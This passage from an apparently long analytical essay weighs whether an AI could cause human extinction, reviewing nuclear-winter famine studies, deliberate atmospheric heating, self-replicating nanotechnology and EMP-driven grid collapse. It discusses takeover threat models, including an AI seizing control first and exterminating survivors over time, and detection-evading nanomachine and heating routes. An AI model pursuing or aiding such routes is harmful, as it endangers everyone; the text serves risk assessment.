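No exact number of survivors separates recovery from extinction, because the outcome also depends on where they are. Two thousand people in one fertile valley might recover where twenty thousand, scattered across several continents in groups of ten, would not. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, a catastrophe must leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce to cause extinction. The calculation above therefore uses 5,000 only for convenience. If the true minimum were 50,000, a disease would still have to kill all but about one person in 164,000.

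### Nuclear war and the famine after it

Vermeer argues that an AI would probably not cause extinction even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. People live in too many places for the weapons to target them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

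Most of the deaths from a nuclear war would come later, from hunger. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. In the best-known estimate of the resulting famine, by Xia and colleagues (2022, cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins), more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

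The study assumes a week-long war in May that puts between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. A climate model calculates the changes in temperature, sunlight and rain over the following years. A crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and a model of ocean fishing then use these changes to estimate how much food each country can still produce. The study also assumes that countries stop trading food and that people use up their stores in the first year.

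| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | People killed directly | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15 °C at the worst point, and crop calories fall by about 90% within three or four years. Famine threatens roughly fifteen times as many people as the bombs kill.

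The last column assumes that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to live on and gives the rest nothing, and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead, so it isn't a simple forecast of deaths. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone on Earth if people wasted none, ate all the crops now grown for animals and shared food equally between countries. That much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but many of the deaths would depend on human decisions.

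Even in the model's worst case, about 1.4 billion of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion would still have food, minus those the bombs had already killed. Humanity would therefore not go extinct unless something else killed the survivors too. Australia and New Zealand fare best, partly because Australian wheat holds up well in the simulations.

### How reliable are the nuclear winter estimates?

The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast the famine study with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot to form and spread, and therefore milder effects. Height matters because soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, whereas rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks.

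The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, traced the chain of causes from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society, and found that uncertainty grows with each step. The biggest gaps concern the fires, their emissions and how people would respond. Records of past city fires may be a poor guide to modern cities, which have different materials and layouts, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. The review did no modelling of its own, excluded radioactive fallout and did not estimate how many people would die.

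The committee also criticised the wars that earlier studies had assumed. Many used tens of thousands of warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The largest war in the committee's scenarios uses 2,000 warheads, less than half of the 4,400 in the famine study's worst case, although the amount of soot also depends on what burns. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the organisation advised focusing less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". Its main recommendation was that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results.

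Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the scientists divide largely by employer. Those at universities and civilian laboratories tend to find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. He thinks institutional interests have shaped the argument, since a country has less reason to strike first if its own harvests would then fail. Possible bias is a good reason to examine both groups' assumptions, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a burning city makes. Ross also says that criticism of the civilian scientists is not always dubious. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

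Only a nuclear war would let anyone observe how severe a nuclear winter would be. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022), which looks for balanced diets that people could produce with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, acknowledges that there are no empirical data on this. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023), a study of how New Zealand might feed itself with all its trade cut off, includes a case with no nuclear winter.

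The famine study could overstate or understate the number of deaths. It leaves out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light, which could save lives. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that would come through a damaged ozone layer, all of which would add to the deaths. The dispute over soot may change the death toll by billions, but it matters less for extinction, because the sceptics expect more survivors and their opponents' worst case still leaves more than a billion.

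### Heating the planet on purpose

Ordinary climate change is an unlikely cause of extinction. Vermeer's team expected people to move to places that remained habitable, near the poles if necessary. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill also consider the direct risk of extinction very low, but that Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one model, for example, a type of low cloud that cools the Earth breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times the present level, and this adds another 8 °C of warming. The modellers stress that their result is very uncertain.

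Deliberate heating could use industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. Even people on remote islands would not escape, because they share the same atmosphere. RAND called this route a potential refutation of its hypothesis.

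This route is also the slowest. To make 300 million tonnes in ten years, the attacker would have to produce 30 million tonnes a year and hide both the factories and the rising concentration of the gas from international monitoring. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so most deaths would probably come long after the first abnormal measurements. People could use that time to find and close the factories, but the gas already released would remain, so a warning would be most useful early in production.

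The finding undermines RAND's claim that people are too dispersed for anything to kill them all. It also complicates the case for AI as the threat, because AI has no obvious special role in the route that works best in theory. A state with a large chemical industry might be better able than an AI to attempt it, if any state had a reason to.

### Fast or complete, but not both

The table puts the routes side by side. The durations for engineered disease and deliberate heating are rough guesses, since neither has happened.

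| Route | From trigger to most deaths | Likely survivors | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Hours to about a week | More than 90% of people | No |
| Famine after nuclear war | One to several years | More than a billion, even in the worst case of the main study | Unlikely |
| Natural pandemic | Months to years | 95% or more in 1918 | Very unlikely |
| Engineered disease | Weeks to years, then a search for isolated groups | Mostly people it never reaches | RAND cannot rule it out |
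| Ordinary climate change | Decades to centuries | Most people, though with many deaths | Very unlikely |
| Deliberate heating | Years of production, then probably decades | Possibly none | Yes, according to RAND |

The fastest route would leave billions of people alive, and the one RAND thought most clearly capable of killing everyone would take decades. An explosion is quick because it releases its energy in one place, which is also why it misses people elsewhere. Soot, infection and gas can reach nearly everywhere, but they need time to spread or take effect.

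Engineered disease is the possible exception, since its effects could be sudden if it spread unnoticed first. Even then, to cause extinction, the attacker would have to kill everyone the disease had missed, which would take longer and happen after the attack was no longer secret.

### Does an AI in control need to hurry?

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), makes MIRI's point that a superintelligence need not keep to methods people already know, but mainly argues that conquerors rarely win by killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI could likewise take control first, through a show of force, propaganda or hired helpers, and then cause extinction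 "by any means and over any timespan". A reply in the comments adds that there would be "no hurry", since an AI that kept control would have billions of years.

This is a strong answer to the survivor arithmetic, because the one-in-1.6-million standard applies to an attack that has to succeed before the survivors can organise. An AI that already ruled the world could take a century to find isolated communities one at a time. RAND's account is closer to this than the Observatory acknowledges. It also expects an AI to keep killing after society has collapsed, which is why it requires an AI that can continue without people.

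The Rotterdam example is weaker evidence than it looks. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and they could expect most of the population to live. People who expected to die anyway would have much less reason to give up. The occupation also ended after five years, when outside armies defeated Germany. No outside army would come to free a whole planet, but the example still shows that a quick surrender doesn't guarantee the permanent control that the Observatory's argument depends on.

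One commenter objected that the reply changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction. That is a fair defence of the study but a poor reason for reassurance, because anyone asking whether AI could end humanity has no reason to care whether the killing comes before or after the takeover.

But if an AI can take its time once it is in control, as this reply assumes, it doesn't need to kill everyone at once, and the existential catastrophe may have happened years before anyone dies. Only the seizure of control might have to be fast. A strike that was both quick and complete would require a weapon that could reach every isolated community before the attack began, and none of these routes offers one.

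## Could self-replicating nanotechnology do it?

Molecular nanotechnology is the only proposed weapon that could reach nearly everyone before an attack begins and then act everywhere at the same moment, because each machine could carry a clock.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a newer version of the *AGI Ruin* attack in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, almost every human inhales at least one machine, and a timer then releases a small dose of toxin. They allow for exceptions, such as a person who has spent the past month in a submarine, so the attack would not kill quite everyone.

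The machines would have to build copies of themselves from common materials, spread around the world unnoticed, survive inside people, and keep time so they could all act simultaneously. Most of the published argument is about copying, because without it nobody could make enough machines.

### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea of self-replicating nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", very small machines that would hold each reactive molecule exactly where the next bond should form, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and relies on random collisions. This process is known as mechanosynthesis. A sufficiently versatile assembler could build another assembler.

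Drexler warned in the same book that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out a different design, a factory in which rows of fixed machines assemble products from prepared chemicals. He estimated that such a factory could double its own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

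GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by an organisation that evaluates charities, reports that Drexler considers his analysis of factories firmer than his earlier analysis of assemblers. He also thinks grey goo could not happen by accident. A factory that needs purified chemicals can't consume a forest, but a deliberate attacker could use the factory to build something that can.

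### From one machine to the whole biosphere

Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast grey goo could spread. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the smallest machine able to live on natural material would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. A little under a quarter of that is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon-based machines. The number of doublings needed to get from one machine to that mass follows from

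1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7 × 10³² ≈ 2¹⁰⁹

After 55 of the 109 doublings, the machines together weigh about 60 grams. The last ten doublings produce all but a thousandth of the final mass. If each doubling takes 100 seconds, which Freitas considered a plausible minimum, the process takes about three hours. If each takes a day, it takes three and a half months.

This explains why people might notice nothing until very late. But the calculation assumes that growth never slows, and no living thing grows like that for long. Some bacteria can double every 15 to 20 minutes, but only until they run out of food or suitable conditions.

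### Copying speed and waste heat

Freitas looked for limits that would slow the machines down. One is travel time, since wind would take about a month to carry them round the world from a single place, though releasing them in many places would make this much shorter. Another is scarce ingredients, since the designs that existed in 2000 needed so much sulphur that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

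The strictest limit is heat. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules (MJ). The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more of it into space, so the shortest possible time for the last doubling is

*t* = *E* ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

where *t* is in seconds, *E* is the heat released in joules and *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The first term in the brackets is the power that the Earth radiates, and the second is the power that it receives from the Sun. At 300 K (27 °C), the planet radiates about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts and receives 1.75 × 10¹⁷, which leaves room for about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts from the machines. Freitas's figures imply that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, so it would take 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months.

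| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (about 4 °C of warming) | About 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 320 K | 6 to 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Fast machines would therefore heat the planet enough to be detected, and machines slow enough to avoid this would need months or years. Freitas thought that 4 °C of warming was close to the level climate scientists would notice at once. The early doublings could still be quick. In one of his examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds until they weigh 50 million tonnes, only 0.001% of all living matter. Heat then slows the remaining doublings, which take seven months in total.

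The result depends heavily on the 100 MJ figure. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in principle if nearly every chemical step were reversible. The last column of the table shows how little warning people would get in that case. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and he pointed out that life, after billions of years of evolution, uses about 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon.

His total for the heat also looks too high. He calculated separately that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of what his figures imply for the last doubling alone. Machines that lived on biomass could not release more than that. Using the lower number would reduce the 20 months to about four. The trade-off would remain, but people would have less time to respond.

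Freitas recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite, research into defences, and an immediate ban on experiments with self-copying machines that forage for themselves.

### Two attacks that heat would not reveal

Freitas also considered airborne machines that take their carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air and run on sunlight. Since that sunlight would mostly warm the Earth anyway, excess heat would be a poor way to detect them. He thought such machines would be very difficult to build but theoretically possible. In his example, they double roughly every half-hour. After 1.85 days they reach 1% of the number needed to cover the sky, and about three and a half hours later they reach the full number. They then shade one another, their growth stops accelerating, and they need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Freitas expected sensitive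 dust monitors to detect them long before the sky darkened.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite this work for the claim that such machines could black out the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". In Freitas's calculation, however, the airborne machines feed on the atmosphere, and he treats the much slower destruction of the biosphere as a separate case. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that his numbers are neither an upper nor a lower limit, because he wrongly assumed that one radiation hit would disable a machine and so gave each one heavy shielding. They suggest the true minimum time for consuming the biosphere might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years.

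Lighter shielding would let the machines copy themselves faster, but they would still produce heat. The Earth's surface would have to be nearly 500 °C to radiate away even 10²³ joules in three hours. A three-hour catastrophe therefore needs the near-reversible chemistry that Freitas knew of no way to design.

The other exception is an attack on a timer. A poisoner needs far fewer machines than an attacker who wants to consume every plant and animal, so the machines might never produce a noticeable amount of heat. Freitas discussed attackers who multiply their machines in secret, stop the copying and only then begin to destroy. He thought defenders would have the advantage during the build-up, but only if they had already spread huge numbers of their own microscopic machines through the environment to look for intruders. Nobody has such a defence, and an AI that developed the technology first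 would not face one. Freitas's heat limit therefore answers Drexler's fear of runaway machines well, but it does little to rule out the scenario in which everybody dies in the same second.

### What happened when people tried to build it

In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to find out whether people could build any of this. The project aimed to design, and eventually build, a factory that would make products from strong, stiff, diamond-like materials.

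The first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small can't just release the atoms. It has to bond to them, press them against the surface until they bond there too, and then pull away. The atoms stay on the surface only if their bond to the tool is the one that breaks. In one computer simulation, a tool with germanium at its tip failed in four attempts out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. Two tools might also fuse if they touched, which would make it hard to run many of them side by side.

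Only one experimental group joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months, largely because the atoms on a diamond surface are extremely difficult to image, and without an image nobody can tell whether an atom has moved. The group switched to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch made of surface atoms. The project faded in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond.

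A small project run mostly by theorists can't show that the technology is impossible. But its calculations did not predict the practical problem that stopped the experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares think that inventing such machines is "mostly like a cognitive challenge", which a superintelligence could solve mainly by thinking, with a fairly short testing phase. Moriarty's experience suggests that some obstacles appear only in the laboratory. A more capable researcher would probably have foreseen more of them, though nobody knows how many more.

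Official reviews did not settle the matter either. GiveWell reports that the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would perform. Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence in the scientific literature that the machines were possible, though GiveWell doubted that its criticisms of Drexler's assemblers also applied to his factories. Both reviews had only a few pages on the subject.

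### The chemical objections

Some sceptics go further and argue that a free-living diamond machine could not work outside a laboratory. The fragments needed to build diamond react with almost anything, including air and water, so diamond has to be built in a vacuum. A machine the size of a cell would have to maintain that vacuum while constantly taking in food and expelling waste. Its parts would also tend to stick together without liquid between them, because surface forces are relatively much stronger at that scale.

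Heat is another problem, because molecules shake violently at room temperature, and so would a rigid arm that has to place an atom exactly. Living cells cope because enzymes, the proteins that speed up their reactions, are flexible and work by changing shape. A machine could use enzymes too, but it would then need water and most of a cell's other equipment, and its rigid arms might be useful only for making more rigid arms. Diamond is also very hard to take apart at low temperatures, so a machine inside a diamond shell might be unable to open the shell to make a copy.

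The sceptics conclude that anything able to copy itself outdoors would end up much like existing life, with similar limits. Defenders reply that the sceptics raise each objection while holding the rest of the design fixed. For example, a machine powered by electricity would not have to pass chemical fuel through the wall of its vacuum chamber. Changing several features together might avoid several problems.

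They also propose hybrids, in which modified cells grow and feed while harder parts do what cells can't. GiveWell reports that Drexler prefers to begin with biological materials such as DNA and use them to build harder machines. Richard Jones, one of the physicists GiveWell consulted, doubted that anyone could use soft machines to build hard ones. Moriarty, another of the physicists, was more hopeful about starting with hard materials.

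If the hard parts have to come from a sealed factory, the hybrid is much less dangerous. The factory could still make weapons, but they would not multiply in the open air, so the 109 doublings would no longer apply. No published design shows how a hybrid could feed, copy all its parts and survive outdoors. The idea therefore gives reason to doubt the sceptics' conclusion, but it can't yet be tested.

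### What living cells prove

The strongest evidence that self-copying machines are possible is that they are already common in nature. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Many strains double in 10 to 20 hours, and one recently developed strain doubles in just over two. Algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Some proteins in turn make materials that are not protein, such as bone and wood.

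Evolution has also left room for improvement. It works through small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful immediately, so it seldom produces a device that is useless until complete. Human engineers don't have this restriction, and their aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can carry, at more than ten times the speed.

Cells therefore show that microscopic self-copying machines are possible, but not that one machine could copy itself much faster than algae, avoid every form of detection and also survive inside the human body. Aircraft do outperform birds, but partly because they don't have to grow, find food or reproduce. People build them in factories, from parts that other factories supply. A grey-goo machine would need both an aircraft's performance and a bird's ability to feed and reproduce itself, and no human technology has come close to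 combining them.

A superintelligence need not follow the route that people tried, but Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology as his example because he thought published calculations supported it particularly well. If self-replicating nanotechnology turned out to be impossible, anyone who had found the example persuasive should become somewhat less confident in the general claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares now put less weight on the example of self-replicating nanotechnology. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they still guess that a superintelligence could develop something at least as powerful, but write that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book".

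### Is flesh held together by static cling?

Yudkowsky often explains the advantage of artificial machines by comparing the forces that hold materials together. Diamond is hard because of its network of covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. He has said that living tissue is held together by something like static cling, so a diamond machine could easily cut through it.

A computational physicist objected publicly that this was false as stated. A protein is a long chain of covalent bonds, and the weaker forces only hold the chain in its folded shape. Some proteins also have strong bonds between different parts of the chain. Moderate heat can unfold a protein without breaking the chain, and the protein often refolds when it cools. The physicist also argued that weak bonds are useful, because enzymes need to bend. Yudkowsky answered that he had simplified for a general audience and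 that the extra detail made no difference to how such a machine would kill people.

The critic was right about the chemistry. The website's wording is more careful. It uses "static cling" mainly to describe how proteins fold, and it includes a note that their backbones are covalent. It also explains that a single bond in wood is about as strong as one in diamond. Diamond is a much stronger material because its bonds are denser and more regular.

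Yudkowsky was right that this matters little to the danger. Diamond can be stronger than flesh, but killing a person doesn't require diamond, and the toxin in the website's scenario is a protein. The strength of the material also doesn't settle the harder question of whether anyone could build a machine that delivers the toxin to everybody.

### Carbon on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose research team includes Freitas and Merkle, has recently taken experiments beyond the point where Moriarty's group stopped. In August 2025, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* described molecules that sit on a silicon surface and, once activated, offer a single carbon atom with two hydrogen atoms attached.

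The next step was to transfer carbon to a chosen spot. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp needle over a surface to map its atoms. The researchers reversed the arrangement by standing tool molecules on one piece of silicon and lowering another, flat piece towards them. Each molecule acted as the needle and carried two carbon atoms. The researchers prepared a reactive spot on the flat piece, lowered it until a bond formed, and pulled it away, usually with the carbon still attached.

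The researchers placed the first pair of atoms correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They then added a second pair beside it, with a success rate of 97%, and extended each pair into a chain of four atoms, with success rates of 92% and 84%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70%. They also arranged 18 carbon atoms in the shape of an X.

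In a companion preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 63 at 4 K and 100 at 77 K (−196 °C), and they used it to remove about ten atoms in a row.

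These results weaken the claim that mechanosynthesis is a dead end. They also suggest that theory can help a great deal, although it wasn't enough on its own here. In a simple calculation, the bond that had to break came out slightly stronger than the one that had to hold, yet the right bond usually broke in the experiment. Fuller simulations of the whole process matched what happened, but the company still needed hundreds of attempts to learn how reliable each step was.

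These experiments are very far from producing an independent machine. They took place in a near-perfect vacuum, at temperatures close to or well below that of liquid nitrogen, and a laboratory full of equipment moved each piece. Freitas's smallest machine has about 70 million atoms. To have an even chance of placing them all in pairs without a mistake, a builder could fail only about once in 50 million steps. Real machines might tolerate or repair some errors, and Blue and colleagues were able to remove stray atoms that some steps left on the surface. But at a success rate of 97% per step, the chance of completing even a hundred steps without a mistake is about 5%.

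### What could an experiment settle?

Several of the disagreements are ordinary laboratory questions.

| Disagreement | Experiment that would help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Can a tool place carbon exactly where people want it? | Repeated placement, with an image after each step | Yes, on silicon at 4 K, according to Cowie and colleagues |
| Does the method work on diamond and at room temperature? | The same steps on diamond, at gradually higher temperatures | Moriarty's group gave up on diamond; Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms at 77 K |
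| How much heat does copying release? | Measurement of the energy used to build a known mass | Estimates from 0.1 to 100 MJ/kg |
| Can rigid parts work in water and air? | Tests of single moving parts outside a vacuum | Proteins can; diamond machines exist only as designs |
| Can a non-living machine copy itself from raw materials? | A complete copying cycle in a sealed laboratory | Only living cells do this |

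Success in one of these experiments would show that at least one approach is feasible, while a failure would count against only the design tested. The people GiveWell interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely was very unlikely to be surprised by its progress, unless a government or company ran a large secret project.

Nobody could safely test whether such machines would spread around the world undetected, because the test itself would cause the disaster. Experiments on atoms also can't show how many experiments a superintelligence would need to develop them. Researchers could study part of that question by asking AI systems to predict the results of new laboratory experiments before anyone runs them. Mostly correct predictions would strengthen the view that a superintelligence could develop the machines mainly by reasoning, and would suggest that people might see much less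 of the preparation.

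## Could sudden loss of capacity be enough?

None of the weapons considered so far would clearly kill everyone at once. But an event that directly killed almost nobody could disable the systems that keep people alive, and deaths would follow over days and months. Most people now live in towns and cities that produce little of their own food, and few of them could find safe water if the taps ran dry.

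### From a power cut to hunger

In 2001 the US Congress set up a commission to study attacks using an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an EMP that could black out a region without hurting the people below. The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) describes what would happen next. Most of the effects it describes would follow any long blackout.

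The first problem is water, because pumps and treatment plants run on electricity. The largest plants use about 100 megawatts, too much for backup generators. During an ice storm in January 1998, both plants serving 1.5 million people around Montreal failed, leaving four to eight hours of water. Officials considered evacuating the city before the electricity company got the plants running again. Sewage systems also fail without power. When Hurricane Floyd cut the power in Baltimore in 1999, one pumping station spilled about 90 million litres of waste into the city's waterways. In a longer blackout, people without tap water would be drinking from rivers polluted in this way.

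Filling stations also need electricity to run their pumps, so trucks and emergency generators begin to run out of fuel. Shops hold one to three days of food. Regional warehouses hold about a month's supply, but much of it needs refrigeration, and somebody has to deliver it. Phone networks fail as their batteries and generators run down, which makes it harder to tell people where the remaining supplies are.

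| Need | How long supplies last in a blackout | How long people last without it |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Hours to days from the tap; 1 to 3 days of bottled drinks in shops | 3 to 4 days |
| Food | 1 to 3 days in shops; days to weeks at home; about a month in warehouses | 1 to 2 months |
| Dialysis | Usually a few days, in clinics and hospitals with generators | Usually 1 to 2 weeks |
| Insulin, for type 1 diabetes | Days to months, depending on the patient's own stock | Days to weeks |

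People lose the ability to work long before they die of starvation. The Commission says that a person's judgement suffers after four or five days without food, and after two weeks the average person can do almost nothing. The engineers who are supposed to restore the power would be affected too, and many of them would be looking for food and water for their families anyway.

Repair could take far longer than any of the times in the table. If nothing is broken, a grid can restart within days. But some of its large components are no longer made in the United States and take up to a year to obtain in normal times, so the Commission thought parts of the country could lack power for months, or for a year or more. Automation has also left few workers who can run the systems manually. In November 1999, for example, radio interference stopped two San Diego utilities from controlling their water and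 gas valves remotely, and technicians had to turn the valves by hand. Doing this in every city for months would be much harder than turning a few valves on one day.

The food would last much longer. The Commission reports private American grain stocks of more than 255 million tonnes, or about 850 kg for each of the 300 million people then in the country. At 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram and 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, that is enough for more than three years. Much of it is animal feed, and stocks are lower just before a harvest. Feeding everyone from it would take about 180,000 tonnes a day, or 9,000 truckloads, a small fraction of what American trucks normally carry. A famine in the first year would therefore come mainly from a failure to move and process existing food.

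### Where does the 90% figure come from?

The best-known estimate, that a long national blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year, originated in a novel.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009) is the transcript of a hearing on 10 July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett told the Commission's chairman, William Graham, that he had read an advance copy of *One Second After*, a story about an EMP attack on the United States. In the story, 90% of Americans are dead after a year, and only 25,000 people are left alive in New York City. In communities in the hills of North Carolina, 80% of people die. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic.

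Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He said nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure in a country of 300 million people, most of whom don't provide their own food. He thought a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, or ten percent of the population.

Graham estimated how many people the land could support without modern technology, and did not add up deaths from thirst, disease and hunger. His figure looks low even as an estimate of what the land could support. According to his Commission's report, the United States had about 76 million people in 1900, when farmers worked almost as much land as they do now. That is about 25% of the 2008 population, two and a half times Graham's figure.

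The comparison with 1900 could mislead in either direction, so it doesn't give a reliable death toll. Americans then had steam railways and millions of working horses, and 39% of them lived on farms, so a modern country that suddenly lost its machines might do worse. But it would have better seeds and a great deal of stored grain, which might carry people through until they restored some of the machines.

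In its report, the Commission said only that "many people may ultimately die" if much of the power system failed for a substantial time. It also thought the country could manage the danger at reasonable cost. One of its members, Lowell Wood, put the toll of a blackout lasting more than a year in the "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", and then said most Americans would die. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes him and credits Graham with warning that 90% could die. The blog Energy Skeptic lists a 90% death rate as the Commission's own estimate.

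The 90% figure therefore comes from Graham's answer to a question about a novel. His opinion deserves some weight because he knew far more about the subject than most people, but the figure applies only if the whole country loses power for about a year and cannot get much help from abroad.

### Would the power stay off for a year?

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) spent three years studying this question. The researchers combined laboratory tests with scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons (EPRI, 2019).

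The fast part of the pulse can damage electronics, including the relays that disconnect grid equipment when something goes wrong. The slow part drives currents through long power lines, and these currents can overheat transformers and make the voltage collapse. In *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, Horton (2019) compared the slow part to a severe solar storm.

EPRI concluded that the two parts together could black out a region but not the whole country, and that few large transformers would be damaged. EPRI's earlier study of the slow part alone, *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment*, found that the collapse could cover several states or more, but not the whole country in any scenario. Daily Energy Insider's *Research on impact of electromagnetic pulse on power system critical for utilities* quotes EPRI's chief executive as saying that about a dozen transformers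 would fail, that spares were available and that a restart "could take a few days". He said this before EPRI had finished its work on the fast part.

The 2019 study has three limitations. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* explains that EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts only if companies had already installed protection against the fast part of the pulse. EPRI was also unsure how damaged relays would behave, or how damage to power station controls would affect the grid over time. It studied only the transmission system, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry power over long distances. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton warned readers not to conclude that EPRI had solved the problem, because a pulse "would hit everything".

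Critics thought the study was too reassuring. In its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force warned that the country would not install effective protection if policymakers relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions. The Task Force brought nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry specialists to its 2019 meeting. *Electromagnetic Pulse*, an executive summary from the US energy regulator, FERC, also refers to outages "possibly lasting for months or longer".

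EPRI has an obvious interest in the answer because its members might have to pay for the protection. According to EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the Senate, they account for about 90% of American electricity. But the Commission's evidence has gaps too. The Commission exposed common control systems to a simulated pulse, and every system failed in some way, from poor performance on one connection to physical damage. The tests show that the electronics are vulnerable, but not how long a national grid would take to recover.

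Later work has not settled the matter. In *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies* (2022), Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues still say that pulses could "severely disrupt" large grids, and they propose ways for grid operators to limit the effects of a pulse's slow part with their existing control software. The EMP Commission, in *Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2017), called the combination of cyberattacks, EMP attacks and solar storms an "existential threat" to American infrastructure.

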